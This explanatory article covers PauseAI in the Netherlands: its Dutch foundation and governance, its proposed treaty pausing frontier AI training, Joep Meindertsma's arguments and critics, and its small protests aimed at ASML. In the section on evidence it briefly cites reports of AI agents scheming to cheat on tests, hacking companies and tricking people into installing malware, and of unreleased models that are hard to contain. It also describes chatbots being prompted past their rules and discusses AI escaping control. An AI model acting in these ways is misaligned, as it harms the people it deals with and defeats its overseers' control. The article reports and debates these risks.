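# PauseAI in the Netherlands

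## What is PauseAI in the Netherlands, and how does it differ from Stichting PauseAI?

PauseAI is an international movement that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until their makers can show that they are safe. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its volunteers have since protested in more than a dozen countries. In the Netherlands, the name can refer to Stichting PauseAI or PauseAI Netherlands. Stichting PauseAI is a foundation under Dutch law, with a board, a bank account and an entry in the trade register. It is the legal body of the worldwide organisation, which also calls itself PauseAI Global. PauseAI Netherlands is a looser label for the people who campaign under the PauseAI name for a Dutch audience, and it is unclear whether they form an organisation at all.

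### How it began

The movement grew out of the alarm that followed ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. OpenAI released a markedly more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, used an open letter to ask all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the laboratories did not pause.

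Meindertsma was then running a software firm, Ontola. He had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book arguing that machines far more capable than humans could escape human control. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks, the chance that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The open letter had been a single appeal to companies. PauseAI took the idea to governments and asks them for a treaty that sets no end date for the pause.

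PauseAI was active abroad from its first month, well before it had any legal form. Its first public action was a protest on 23 May 2023 outside the Brussels lobbying office of Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, to demand a summit on pausing AI development. That November its supporters gathered outside Bletchley Park, the English country house where the British government was hosting the first AI Safety Summit. By May 2024 PauseAI could coordinate protests in thirteen countries.

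### The foundation

PauseAI gained a legal form on 13 February 2024 with the creation of Stichting PauseAI. PauseAI tells its donors that it was previously a group of volunteers working in their free time. A *stichting* is a Dutch foundation. It has a board and a stated purpose but, by law, no members, so signing up with PauseAI gives nobody a vote on who runs it. PauseAI's *Legal Information* gives the foundation's purpose as "Mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI." Neither this statement nor the foundation's 2026 policy plan mentions the Netherlands. The plan lists seven activities, including building a community of volunteers, organising protests, passing donations on to suitable projects and researching policy.

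The foundation has ANBI status, the Dutch tax status for public-benefit organisations. Donors can deduct their gifts, and the foundation pays no tax on them. In return, it must serve the public interest, work without a profit motive and publish certain facts about itself. An earlier version of PauseAI's *Legal information* listed the application as pending. PauseAI now dates the status from the day of the founding, so the tax authorities apparently backdated it. The status doesn't require the foundation to do anything in the Netherlands, and Dutch development charities hold it while spending most of their money abroad.

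The board consists of Meindertsma as chairman, Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer and Otto Barten as secretary. They are unpaid but can claim expenses. Barten also founded the Existential Risk Observatory, a separate Dutch non-profit that informs the public and politicians about existential risk. His work there is not part of PauseAI's.

Donations, grants and merchandise sales fund the foundation. In September 2025 PauseAI announced funding from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. Because of this funding, it advertised four paid jobs, none of them for a Dutch organiser: a policy director, a community manager and leaders for the British and French groups.

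PauseAI gives out some of its money as "microgrants", typically under €2,000, for single projects with a clear end, such as renting a venue, making a video or running a survey. The chief executive and the organising director decide who gets one. The recipient signs a letter setting out what the money is for and has to report within a month of finishing. PauseAI says it has funded more than €40,000 of such projects. Local organisers can also apply for a stipend, which PauseAI's fundraising appeal *Help the largest AI activist group grow* set at €2,100 a year. The stipend is meant to cover eight hours of volunteering a week, and an organiser who takes it has to host at least six events a year. The amount is the most a volunteer can receive tax-free under Dutch law, which is one of the few ways the foundation's Dutch seat makes a practical difference to volunteers elsewhere.

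It is harder to establish how much money has passed through the foundation altogether. Its long first financial year ran from its founding to 31 December 2025, and PauseAI undertook to publish an annual report within six months, by the end of June 2026. In May 2026 the legal page carried no report, and two searches found none. According to Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI*, an entry on an online reference site, the foundation reported donations totalling €715,000 up to December 2025. That figure doesn't show how much the foundation spent or on what. The entry more prominently lists revenue of $288,319 for 2024, but that figure is for PauseAI US, a separate charity based in San Francisco.

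### Who decides what

Meindertsma no longer runs PauseAI from day to day. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* records that Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer who had built up the French group, became chief executive in December 2025. He is responsible for strategy, the budget and key outside relationships. Two other paid directors complete the executive team. Irina Tavera supports the national groups and runs campaigns, and Jonathan Moody handles messaging and the press. Under the structure PauseAI described in March 2026, these three set the strategy, allocate resources and choose the themes of international campaigns, after consulting the leaders of the national groups. An advisory council of experienced volunteers, who join by invitation, can argue with them but must accept their final decisions.

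The board in the Netherlands oversees strategy, the annual budget and any major change of structure. These need its approval, so it could reject a budget. It is not involved in daily operations, such as choosing the next campaign or deciding where to hold the next protest.

PauseAI's national groups campaign within their own countries. PauseAI expects them to coach local communities, hold national events, lobby their country's politicians and deal with its press. PauseAI Global supplies the sign-up system, flyers, coaching and some of the money. National groups follow the common strategy but should adapt it to local conditions, and many have their own website and legal entity. In March 2026, all except those in the United States, France and the United Kingdom ran on volunteers.

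The demands on a full national chapter are fairly heavy for a volunteer organisation. It signs a memorandum of understanding with PauseAI Global and appoints a national lead and a communications lead. Then come the monthly targets that PauseAI sets:

- new sign-ups, from five for a chapter with up to twenty active people to twenty for one with more than fifty
- at least twenty signatures under PauseAI's public statement
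- a planning meeting, with notes for the global staff
- a social event and one campaign action, such as handing out flyers or meeting an official's staff
- three or four social media posts every week

There should also be a public protest every three months. PauseAI describes all of these as goals and accepts that not every chapter will meet them each month. But if a chapter falls short for three months without getting in touch, the global organising director steps in, and the chapter may go back to being an informal community.

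The federation's charter, which PauseAI (2026) issued on 26 March, makes the same distinction. A local group is an informal gathering of people who want to organise under the PauseAI banner. It needs permission from the lead of the country's chapter or from the organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. A chapter is a formally recognised unit that has shown it can sustain campaigns, hold a core team together and keep to PauseAI's standards. It gets more support and carries more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

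Under the charter, a local group can cover a city or a country, so Dutch volunteers could legitimately organise nationwide as PauseAI without forming a chapter.

### Is there a Dutch chapter?

PauseAI probably has no Dutch national chapter, or at least had none in early 2026. In February 2026 it listed the leaders of national chapters in twelve countries, including Germany, Spain, Nigeria, Kenya and Serbia, and listed the leader of the British group with the central staff. It listed nobody for a Dutch chapter. The abbreviation "NL" appears only beside the names of Van den Ingh and Barten, who are listed as members of the global board.

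This omission is some evidence against a formally recognized Dutch chapter, because PauseAI offers each new chapter a place on that page during setup. It is not conclusive, because the page may have been out of date or a chapter could have formed later in the year. A secondary list from spring 2026 does include a Dutch chapter, but PauseAI's own list deserves more weight on formal recognition because PauseAI grants that recognition.

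Searches for "PauseAI Netherlands" and "PauseAI Nederland" turned up no Dutch website, named leader, separate legal entity or membership figure. PauseAI publishes only worldwide figures. In September 2025 it reported having more than 600 members, and chapters in thirteen countries, but didn't say how many members were Dutch. In March 2026 its website had three pages about the Australian chapter and none about a Dutch one. The lack of a Dutch page is weak evidence, because other chapters have their own sites and no page there either.

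PauseAI's announcements of protests in the Netherlands also suggest that it has no working Dutch chapter. It announced a demonstration in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025 in its international newsletter, in English. The newsletter described the Netherlands as the birthplace of PauseAI but named no Dutch group as organiser. An undated PauseAI sign-up page for an Amsterdam protest lists the host as Benjamin Schmidt, which is also the name of PauseAI's German leader. A working Dutch chapter would normally put its name to a protest in the Dutch capital. Dutch volunteers may still have done much of the work on the ground.

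It seems odd that the Netherlands, where PauseAI began, has no national group when Serbia and Kenya do. This is probably because the Dutch founders never needed one. They made up PauseAI itself, and as the movement spread they became the board of the international body. Early Dutch supporters could join the central organisation directly. Even later on, when PauseAI Global was looking for a communications director, it offered the choice of working remotely or in Utrecht.

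### Why a Dutch board does not make it a Dutch campaign

The foundation's Dutch seat determines which law governs it and which tax office it deals with, but has little effect on where or for whom it campaigns. Its purpose is not limited to one country, and the federation leaves national lobbying to national groups. If the Netherlands has no such group, the foundation's board does not automatically take on that role.

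The American case shows that the shared name can mislead. PauseAI US has its own leadership and income, and in 2026 the international organisation publicly withdrew its endorsement of that leadership. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a post sharing the announcement for discussion, remarked that the two shared their branding but apparently not much else. Several people in the discussion said they had taken the American group's conduct for that of PauseAI as a whole. In the Netherlands, people are more likely to mistake the international organisation for the national group, and to read the foundation's donor total as a Dutch campaign budget or its worldwide membership as a Dutch following.

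The foundation has also funded PauseAI's work in Britain. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, put the cost of that group's staff and activities at about £100,000 a year, which PauseAI Global had been paying. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, it could do so only until the end of June 2026, after which the British group would have to find its own funds. Gifts made to Stichting PauseAI before then, which donors could deduct from Dutch income tax, may well have helped to pay for protests in London.

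## What does PauseAI want, and how does Joep Meindertsma argue for it?

The treaty PauseAI wants would apply before a company starts to train a powerful general-purpose AI system. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through thousands of chips to produce a model. The safety tests that governments began to propose in 2023 come later, just before release. Meindertsma thinks that is too late, because a company could lose control of a dangerous model, or a hacker could steal it, before the public sees it.

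### The treaty

Under the proposal PauseAI (2024) set out in October 2024, all members of the United Nations would sign a treaty creating an international AI safety agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the new agency's permission twice.

It would need permission first to train a model above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a cut-off of one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That is low, since models of that size can run on a phone. For the most powerful general systems, the agency could agree only if their safety "can be guaranteed". This stricter rule covers any system that meets one of three conditions:

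- it has more than a trillion parameters
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4

After training, the developer would need permission again to release the model. Independent experts would try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the agency would allow release only if the experts found no dangerous capabilities. The stricter rule does not cover narrow systems, such as software that spots cancer in medical images. To catch anyone training in secret, inspectors would track specialised chips, visit data centres, monitor energy use and encourage whistleblowers.

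The pause could become permanent. PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever find a way to control such systems, and says that in that case governments should never allow anyone to train them. In its charter, PauseAI Global (2026) says it is not asking for development to stop permanently. The two statements are compatible only if the safety problem has a solution.

The proposal also covers a time when training a dangerous model costs a few thousand dollars and needs no data centre. PauseAI suggests that governments should then consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and slowing the improvement of computer chips, which would be far more intrusive than inspecting a handful of companies.

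### How the wording changed

The GPT-4 threshold came from the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). Barten and Meindertsma adopted it in an opinion piece for Time that July. They wanted governments to ban the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4, based on the amount of computation used and adjusted for more efficient methods. Developers could train such a model only once regulators were convinced that it would not escape control.

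In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) replaced the mention of GPT-4 in its demand with "the most powerful general AI systems", but the threshold hardly changed. The limits on size and computation stayed the same, and the third condition became a score above 86 percent, about what GPT-4 had scored, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

The route to a treaty changed more. The 2024 version relied on the international AI summits. By 2025 three of these had produced nothing binding, so PauseAI called for a new, faster process that includes the United States and China and no single country can veto. In April 2026, it also proposed that a large enough coalition of countries could block the release of a superhuman system even if it were safe, for instance because they objected to the values its makers had given it (PauseAI, 2026).

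PauseAI's *Theory of Change* already used the phrase "frontier AI" in October 2024, when the proposal still named GPT-4. The condition for ending the pause has also varied. The 2026 charter asks for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, while PauseAI elsewhere says "until we can prove it's safe". Governments could agree on standards within a few years without anyone having proved that AI is safe. On the sign-up page for an Amsterdam protest, PauseAI made a looser demand for a ban on superhuman AI, which would leave companies free to train models well beyond GPT-4.

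### Meindertsma's argument

Meindertsma made his case at length in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, and again in July 2025 in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. AI that is far more capable than people could do irreversible harm.
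2. Developers cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and progress has outrun expectations.
3. Nobody can show that such a model would be safe.
4. AI researchers themselves see a substantial chance of disaster.
5. Governments can end a pause at any time, but nobody can undo the creation of a superintelligence.
6. So developers should have to show that a model is safe before they train it, and governments should stop them until they can.

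Meindertsma likes to illustrate the first step with computer security. He put the price of a "zero-day", a software flaw that its makers don't know about, at about $100,000. If AI could find them for cents, attackers would have a head start, because defenders need weeks to repair their systems. His account of how AI could cause extinction is less specific. People who build a road over an anthill have nothing against ants, and he argues that a superintelligence might likewise destroy humanity while pursuing some other goal.

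The opinion piece in Time compared a conflict with such an AI to a chess game against the champion Magnus Carlsen, whose moves you can't predict even though you know he will win. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, objected that the cleverer side can lose if it starts from a weak enough position, and said he could beat a chess computer that had no queen. That is a fair criticism of the analogy, though an AI connected to much of the world's infrastructure would hardly start from such a weak position.

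The third step is the weakest as Meindertsma states it. He asks for AI that is "provably safe", meaning mathematically guaranteed not to do certain terrible things. Greenberg pointed out that a system able to find security flaws can always help an attacker, and that even a torch is not provably safe, since someone could use it as a club. Meindertsma conceded that he could not define the standard exactly, which he would leave to experts, and that he was not convinced anyone could meet it. His evidence that current systems are unsafe is that users have used prompts to make virtually every chatbot break its rules. This worrying evidence shows that developers cannot reliably control what their models do, but it doesn't show that the models would escape human control.

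It is easier to defend a weaker version of the step, that the public can expect a serious safety case from developers, as it does from the builders of aircraft or nuclear plants, without requiring proof that disaster is impossible. But this version needs a standard for what makes a safety case good enough, and PauseAI hasn't given one.

According to Corporate Crime Reporter, AI researchers on average see a 14 percent chance that superintelligent AI will lead to very bad outcomes such as human extinction. Meindertsma asks whether you would board a test flight if the engineers gave it those odds of crashing. The figure comes from a survey, almost certainly the one that AI Impacts, an American research group, ran in 2022 among people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Some 738 replied, about 17 percent of those contacted. They were asked to suppose that machines would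 one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The average for that outcome was 14 percent, but the median was 5 percent, so a very worried minority pulled the average up. The question was also about human-level machines in general, not superintelligence. Aircraft engineers have crash data, whereas these researchers were guessing about something that has never happened. Meindertsma might reply that he would not board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing either, and the argument doesn't depend on the higher number. In 2024 he said that a 1 percent chance of the next training run producing a dangerous system was reason enough to stop, and that the world had already passed that point.

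Much of the dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the same forum, places it on those who want a pause, because societies don't halt most new technologies. Meindertsma answers with the fifth step. When Greenberg told him that developers might find his conditions frustratingly vague, he agreed that they were vague and said that continuing development was the irreversible decision.

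### Do the precedents fit?

In the 2025 interview, Meindertsma compared AI chips to equipment for enriching uranium. A country can buy the equipment, but it has to accept surveillance and safety checks. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also cites the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the refrigerator and spray-can chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

The CFC ban, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, is the most impressive of these. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* notes that all 197 countries joined and that emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99 percent since 1986. Schwab, discussing lessons for AI, attributes this partly to measurable indicators that policymakers could act on and partly to trade measures against countries that stayed out. An AI treaty could copy the trade measures. The indicators would be harder to copy, because there is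 no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. CFC manufacturers could also sell substitutes, while a company that gives up the most capable AI has nothing equally valuable to sell.

The comparison with the laser ban holds in one respect, because governments agreed on the ban in 1995, before the weapons had come into general use. But it covered a single weapon of modest military value and did not restrict any other use of lasers. With general-purpose AI, the same training run can produce both useful and dangerous systems. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, supports a treaty but counts telling benign AI from dangerous AI among the main difficulties of checking compliance.

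Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AI, since both need rare equipment from a few suppliers. "We can prevent countries from making nuclear bombs," Meindertsma says, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all made them. The world has survived those failures, but if a single superintelligence is enough to end humanity, an AI treaty could not fail even once. The system of nuclear agreements also took decades to build. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion text to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt, traces that system through separate agreements in 1956, 1970 and 1991. PauseAI says there may not be time for even an ordinary treaty.

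### Would others carry on?

Greenberg asked Meindertsma whether a pause would hand the lead to careless companies and hostile states. Meindertsma agreed that a badly designed one would. He said that fines are not enough and that governments have to make the training itself difficult, which they could do through the chips it requires. Nvidia designs almost all of the chips used for training, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which is why PauseAI makes demands of ASML too.

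This is a good answer for small rogue groups but a weaker one for the United States and China, which would both first have to agree to the controls. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* casts doubt on whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was complying. PauseAI once argued that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough because China was far behind, but by late 2026 the best Chinese models trailed by only some months. In 2023 Meindertsma and Barten thought the United States and Britain could pause on their own at short notice, but by 2025 Meindertsma was saying that no country could be expected to do so alone.

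Limits on training would also leave a technical gap because, as Tan points out, AI increasingly improves by using more computing power when it answers a question. Supervising everyone who buys chips, as Meindertsma suggests, could close part of that gap, but it would mean monitoring how people use AI as well as who builds it. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that global enforcement of this kind brings an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Meindertsma has acknowledged a similar danger in another proposal, to concentrate all advanced AI work in one international organisation. He said he would still rather have that power under democratic control than in OpenAI's hands.

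### What about the benefits, and the evidence?

Meindertsma told Greenberg that AI systems can be very valuable and that it would be a mistake to stop too early. He argues that during a pause people could keep using every existing model, and only the largest new ones would have to wait. That would protect the benefits people already have, but it wouldn't help a patient who needs a drug that a more capable model would have helped to discover, and the harm the delay does to that patient can't be undone.

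Other critics see no evidence that AI will escape human control. The German researcher Theresa Züger made this objection in *Meet the AI protest group campaigning against human extinction*, a Wired profile of Meindertsma and his followers (Meaker, 2023). Greenberg raised a similar objection with Meindertsma, that dangerous AI would already have caused disasters if it were close. Meindertsma answered that governments must act before the danger arrives, and that nobody can say when that will be.

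The objection has since weakened. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. In November 2026 Axios reported, in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release", that both companies had unreleased models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. These reports are evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, though none of them describes a machine takeover.

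### What AI companies now ask for

Barten and Meindertsma predicted in 2023 that measures that looked unrealistic could quickly gain support once people understood the danger. Some of that support has come from within the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. In November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

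Amodei opposes a general pause. Under his plan, training goes ahead unless the government finds a reason to block it, whereas PauseAI wants training to stop unless the developer can give a reason to continue. The employees asked for the means to slow down, which commits nobody to using them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have come closer to Meindertsma's view of the burden of proof. According to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026), they suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards, though the laboratories would set these limits themselves.

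In July 2025 Meindertsma described PauseAI's main goal as keeping AI from becoming good enough to contribute meaningfully to AI research. By late 2026 AI had reached that level, doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research and writing most of their code.

### Critics and coverage in the Netherlands

Some of Meindertsma's firmest Dutch critics also campaign against the power of technology companies. Marleen Stikker directs Waag, an Amsterdam institute for technology and society. In *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023), an interview for the Dutch public broadcaster HUMAN, she dismissed the worry that AI will soon lead a life of its own as "onzin" (nonsense), though she was not replying to Meindertsma by name. Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, gave a fuller version of the objection to the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer. *Losgeslagen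 superintelligentie* (van Heezik, 2023) reports that Dobbe thinks talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does and gives companies a convenient way to avoid regulation.

Meindertsma told the magazine that people who worry about extinction also care about the other dangers. He had helped start a Dutch petition that June, and had shifted its emphasis from extinction to bias, disinformation and privacy because more people would sign it that way. Waag and the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom still refused to sign. Dobbe's point is plausible for companies that warn of distant dangers while lobbying against current rules. It fits PauseAI poorly, because PauseAI wants much stricter regulation than the companies do.

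The article in De Groene treats Meindertsma as part of a rich and well-connected international lobby. Van Heezik calls him an activist and tech entrepreneur and remarks on how easily he uses "p-doom", Silicon Valley slang for the probability of extinction by AI. The article also suggests that young followers of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, including Meindertsma, don't always realise that technology billionaires paid for Bostrom's institute. Still, it lets him respond, and it reports his view that an AI with the potential to end humanity could possibly exist within a year. That year ended in November 2024 without a catastrophe, though he had spoken only of a possibility.

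PauseAI's list of Dutch coverage also includes the newspaper AD, interviews with Meindertsma in Leidsch Dagblad and on the podcast De Dataloog, and pieces in NRC in 2023 and 2024, including an interview with three PauseAI members. The list has no programme by a national broadcaster, and searches found no television or radio interview with Meindertsma.

Foreign reporters were amused at first. Volpicelli (2023), covering the first protest in Brussels for Politico, wrote of "doomsayers" and a "small but devoted group". Meindertsma thought the article fair. By April 2024 he was more bothered that the story was losing its novelty and that journalists had barely covered some of the later protests.

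## What has it done in The Hague and Amsterdam?

PauseAI has held at least two protests in the Netherlands, in The Hague in August 2023 and in Amsterdam in December 2025. It probably held another in The Hague in October 2023. Turnout is known only for the Amsterdam protest, which drew about 25 people. Searches found no press reports of any of the three.

### The Hague, 2023

The first protest took place on Friday 11 August 2023 at Wijnhaven, in the centre of The Hague near several ministries. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an Australian group with similar aims, had advertised it for 4 to 5 pm. PauseAI said its purpose was to demand "a pause on dangerous AI development". Activists gave speeches, handed out flyers and talked to local residents. They asked the Dutch government to make reducing the risks of AI a priority, a much milder request than a pause.

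The Hague was also a planned location for an international protest on Saturday 21 October 2023, shortly before the British AI Safety Summit. The demands in the announcement were not specific to the Netherlands (PauseAI, 2023). PauseAI asked politicians to stop companies from building a superintelligence, through rules that apply before training begins, and asked companies to support a pause in principle. It told the summit's guests to put safety before economic growth.

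PauseAI's press release announced protests in eight countries. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, a forum post from the day before the protests, listed six. Both included The Hague. Campaign for AI Safety later confirmed that the international protests had gone ahead, but didn't mention The Hague. The Dutch protest probably happened, since the organisers were still inviting people the day before, but nobody seems to have recorded how many came.

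No documented Dutch protest followed for more than two years. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) named six of the thirteen countries where PauseAI protested on 13 May 2024. The Netherlands was not one of the six, but could have been among the other seven. PauseAI also lists a protest for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, but searches found no Dutch event alongside it.

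### Amsterdam, December 2025

On 13 December 2025 about 25 people, by PauseAI's own count, protested in Amsterdam. They wanted the Dutch government and ASML, which makes chip-making machines, to cut off supplies to companies developing superintelligence. The government sits in The Hague and ASML is based in Veldhoven, in the south of the country, so the protest may have been aimed at the press as much as at either of them. In its advance notice, PauseAI hoped that media coverage would show how fragile the supply chain for AI chips is, and therefore how feasible a treaty would be. The protest does not seem to have received that coverage.

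The undated PauseAI sign-up page that names the German leader, Benjamin Schmidt, as host was probably for a different Amsterdam protest. A copy from 5 April 2026 still shows one person as "going". Luma, the events site, changes this to "went" after an event ends, as it did for Effective Altruism Amsterdam's talk *Should we pause AI?*. The sign-up page also doesn't mention ASML. Nothing indicates that Schmidt's protest took place, and searches found no other PauseAI protest in the Netherlands in 2026.

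Although the host was German, Dutch volunteers were trying to set up a PauseAI chapter at about that time. PauseAI's *2026 Kickstart* invited people to a meeting early that year to hear Meindertsma speak and "establish a working structure for the Dutch chapter". Eleven people signed up. Somo's *PauseAI NL foundational event + Drinks!*, an events calendar entry, lists a second meeting on 14 May. PauseAI NL put the chapter's goals and structure on the agenda again, so the volunteers had evidently not settled them. Schmidt was to come from Germany to share his experience of talking to politicians, and Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, was to teach participants by video how to pitch their case. Eight people had signed up.

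Schmidt therefore seems to be an experienced neighbour helping a very small group get started. It is unclear whether PauseAI has since recognised that group as a chapter.

### Tactics and turnout

Schmidt's page promised a permit, no blocked traffic, and free signs, water and snacks. PauseAI took similar care with a demonstration at the European Parliament in Brussels on 23 February 2026, obtaining police authorisation and asking everyone to read its code of conduct beforehand.

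Other activists in Amsterdam have been less restrained. In early November 2026, hundreds of people protested at a data centre that Microsoft is building there (Wilkins, 2026, *Hundreds of Protestors Bust Into Construction Site to Stop Microsoft Data Center*). *Aktivisták hatoltak be a Microsoft épülő adatközpontjának területére Amszterdamban* (Haász, 2026) describes two groups, one objecting to the social and environmental damage of the AI boom and the other to Microsoft's services for the Israeli army and the American immigration agency ICE. PauseAI doesn't appear to have taken part. The protest made the news in Hungary and the United States, perhaps as much because of its size as because of the trespassing.

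A closer comparison is London, where more than 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026. That was at least twelve times as many as in Amsterdam eleven weeks earlier. PauseAI organised the London march with other groups, including Pull the Plug, which campaigns against harm from current AI products. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Transformer's independent report on the march, described a coalition whose members had quite different reasons for being there. The Amsterdam demand was much narrower and would have appealed mainly to people who already worried about superintelligence.

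But London's protests started small too, with about 20 people in May 2024 by Gordon's count. By 21 November 2026, a London march for an AI pause had drawn about 1,000, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Mills (2026) names PauseAI as the organiser in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. The British group had paid staff for part of that time, which probably helped.

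The Netherlands is large enough for a bigger protest. Sweden has far fewer inhabitants, yet several hundred people joined a PauseAI demonstration in Stockholm in December 2026, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026). Germany has had more trouble drawing protesters. Walsroder Zeitung's September 2026 profile of Schmidt, *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt*, was about how few people protest about AI.

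### Why ASML?

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A chip factory prints circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. ASML's older machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while its EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb this light, so mirrors guide it through a vacuum. Finer lines put more transistors on a chip, which can then do more calculations with the same electricity, and this matters a great deal in training runs that last for months.

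Bond University's *Why Netherlands not Washington or Beijing may shape AI's future* claims that there can be no cutting-edge AI without EUV machines. This is slightly too strong. Chinese manufacturers make AI chips with older machines by exposing the same layer several times to print fine lines, though this costs more and spoils more chips. PauseAI's narrower claim that there is "no quick path to superintelligence" without ASML is fair.

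PauseAI wants the Dutch government to make ASML supply only customers that:

- commit to a moratorium on superintelligence in binding agreements
- submit to checks by an independent regulatory commission
- require the same of their own business customers

ASML's customers make chips and don't generally train the most powerful AI models, so the proposal would depend mainly on the last condition. TSMC, ASML's largest customer, would have to bind Nvidia. Nvidia would have to bind the companies that buy its chips for data centres, and those companies would have to bind the AI developers who rent their computing power. PauseAI argues that medical research and climate modelling could continue. In effect, the Netherlands would impose a version of PauseAI's treaty by contract before other governments had agreed to one.

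### Could the Dutch government impose this?

The government is the right body to address, because under EU law each member state controls its own exports. A month before the protest, ASML told the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) in a statement that governments use licences to decide which customers can have which systems, and that it keeps strictly to the rules.

The Netherlands has used this power before. In 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte had visited the White House, it withdrew the licence for the most advanced machines bound for China, and in 2023 it restricted more equipment (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). Those measures kept machines out of one country for national security reasons. PauseAI's conditions would also apply to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and would depend on what companies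 several steps down the supply chain do with the chips.

They would also put much more money at risk than the 2023 restrictions did, when China accounted for about a third of ASML's revenue. In 2025, less than 1 percent of ASML's revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe, so it would lose almost its whole market if its customers in Asia and America refused the conditions.

Both earlier restrictions followed American pressure. The United States would almost certainly oppose these conditions, which would fall on Nvidia and the American AI laboratories, and it could retaliate strongly. ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and the American Foreign Direct Product Rule lets Washington control foreign goods that rely on American technology. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give the Netherlands 150 days to align its controls on China with the American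 ones. After that, Washington would extend the rule to any machine with even one American component. The Dutch government sent a delegation to lobby against the bill. In November, *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) still described a risk of renewed American pressure on ASML's sales to China.

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, are more optimistic. They argue that Europe has leverage because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep the machines out of China. Casteels accepts the reasoning but points out that the Netherlands would find it much harder to replace American parts and markets than the United States would to do without Dutch consent. That seems right, and a Dutch government would be unlikely to risk a dispute with Washington over a demand backed by 25 people.

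### Would it slow AI down?

The EUV machines that factories already own would keep running. *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage*, a forum post about a similar export ban, predicts that chip production would eventually stop because the machines need maintenance from ASML, though its author doesn't know how much they need. PauseAI doesn't specify whether "supply" includes spare parts and servicing, which would make the demand far stronger.

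PauseAI also says that ASML has installed a way to shut its machines down remotely. In July 2026 ASML confirmed only that it can account for every installed machine through the data the machines send back. Shutting them down would stop production of phone chips as well as AI chips.

Secretly reselling an EUV machine would be hard, because it is about the size of a bus and needs specialists to install it. Even so, that same July the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that the US government believed one might have reached China. ASML denied this.

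Chips are much harder to track. They are small and easy to resell, and developers can rent them in another country. The same chips can also run climate models or train chatbots. To check that customers were keeping their promises, a regulator would need access to data centres and to records of large training runs, mostly in countries where the Dutch government has no authority. PauseAI's advance notice specified a Dutch regulator, which could inspect those places only if the companies agreed to inspections as a condition of getting their machines.

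### Replies and rival proposals

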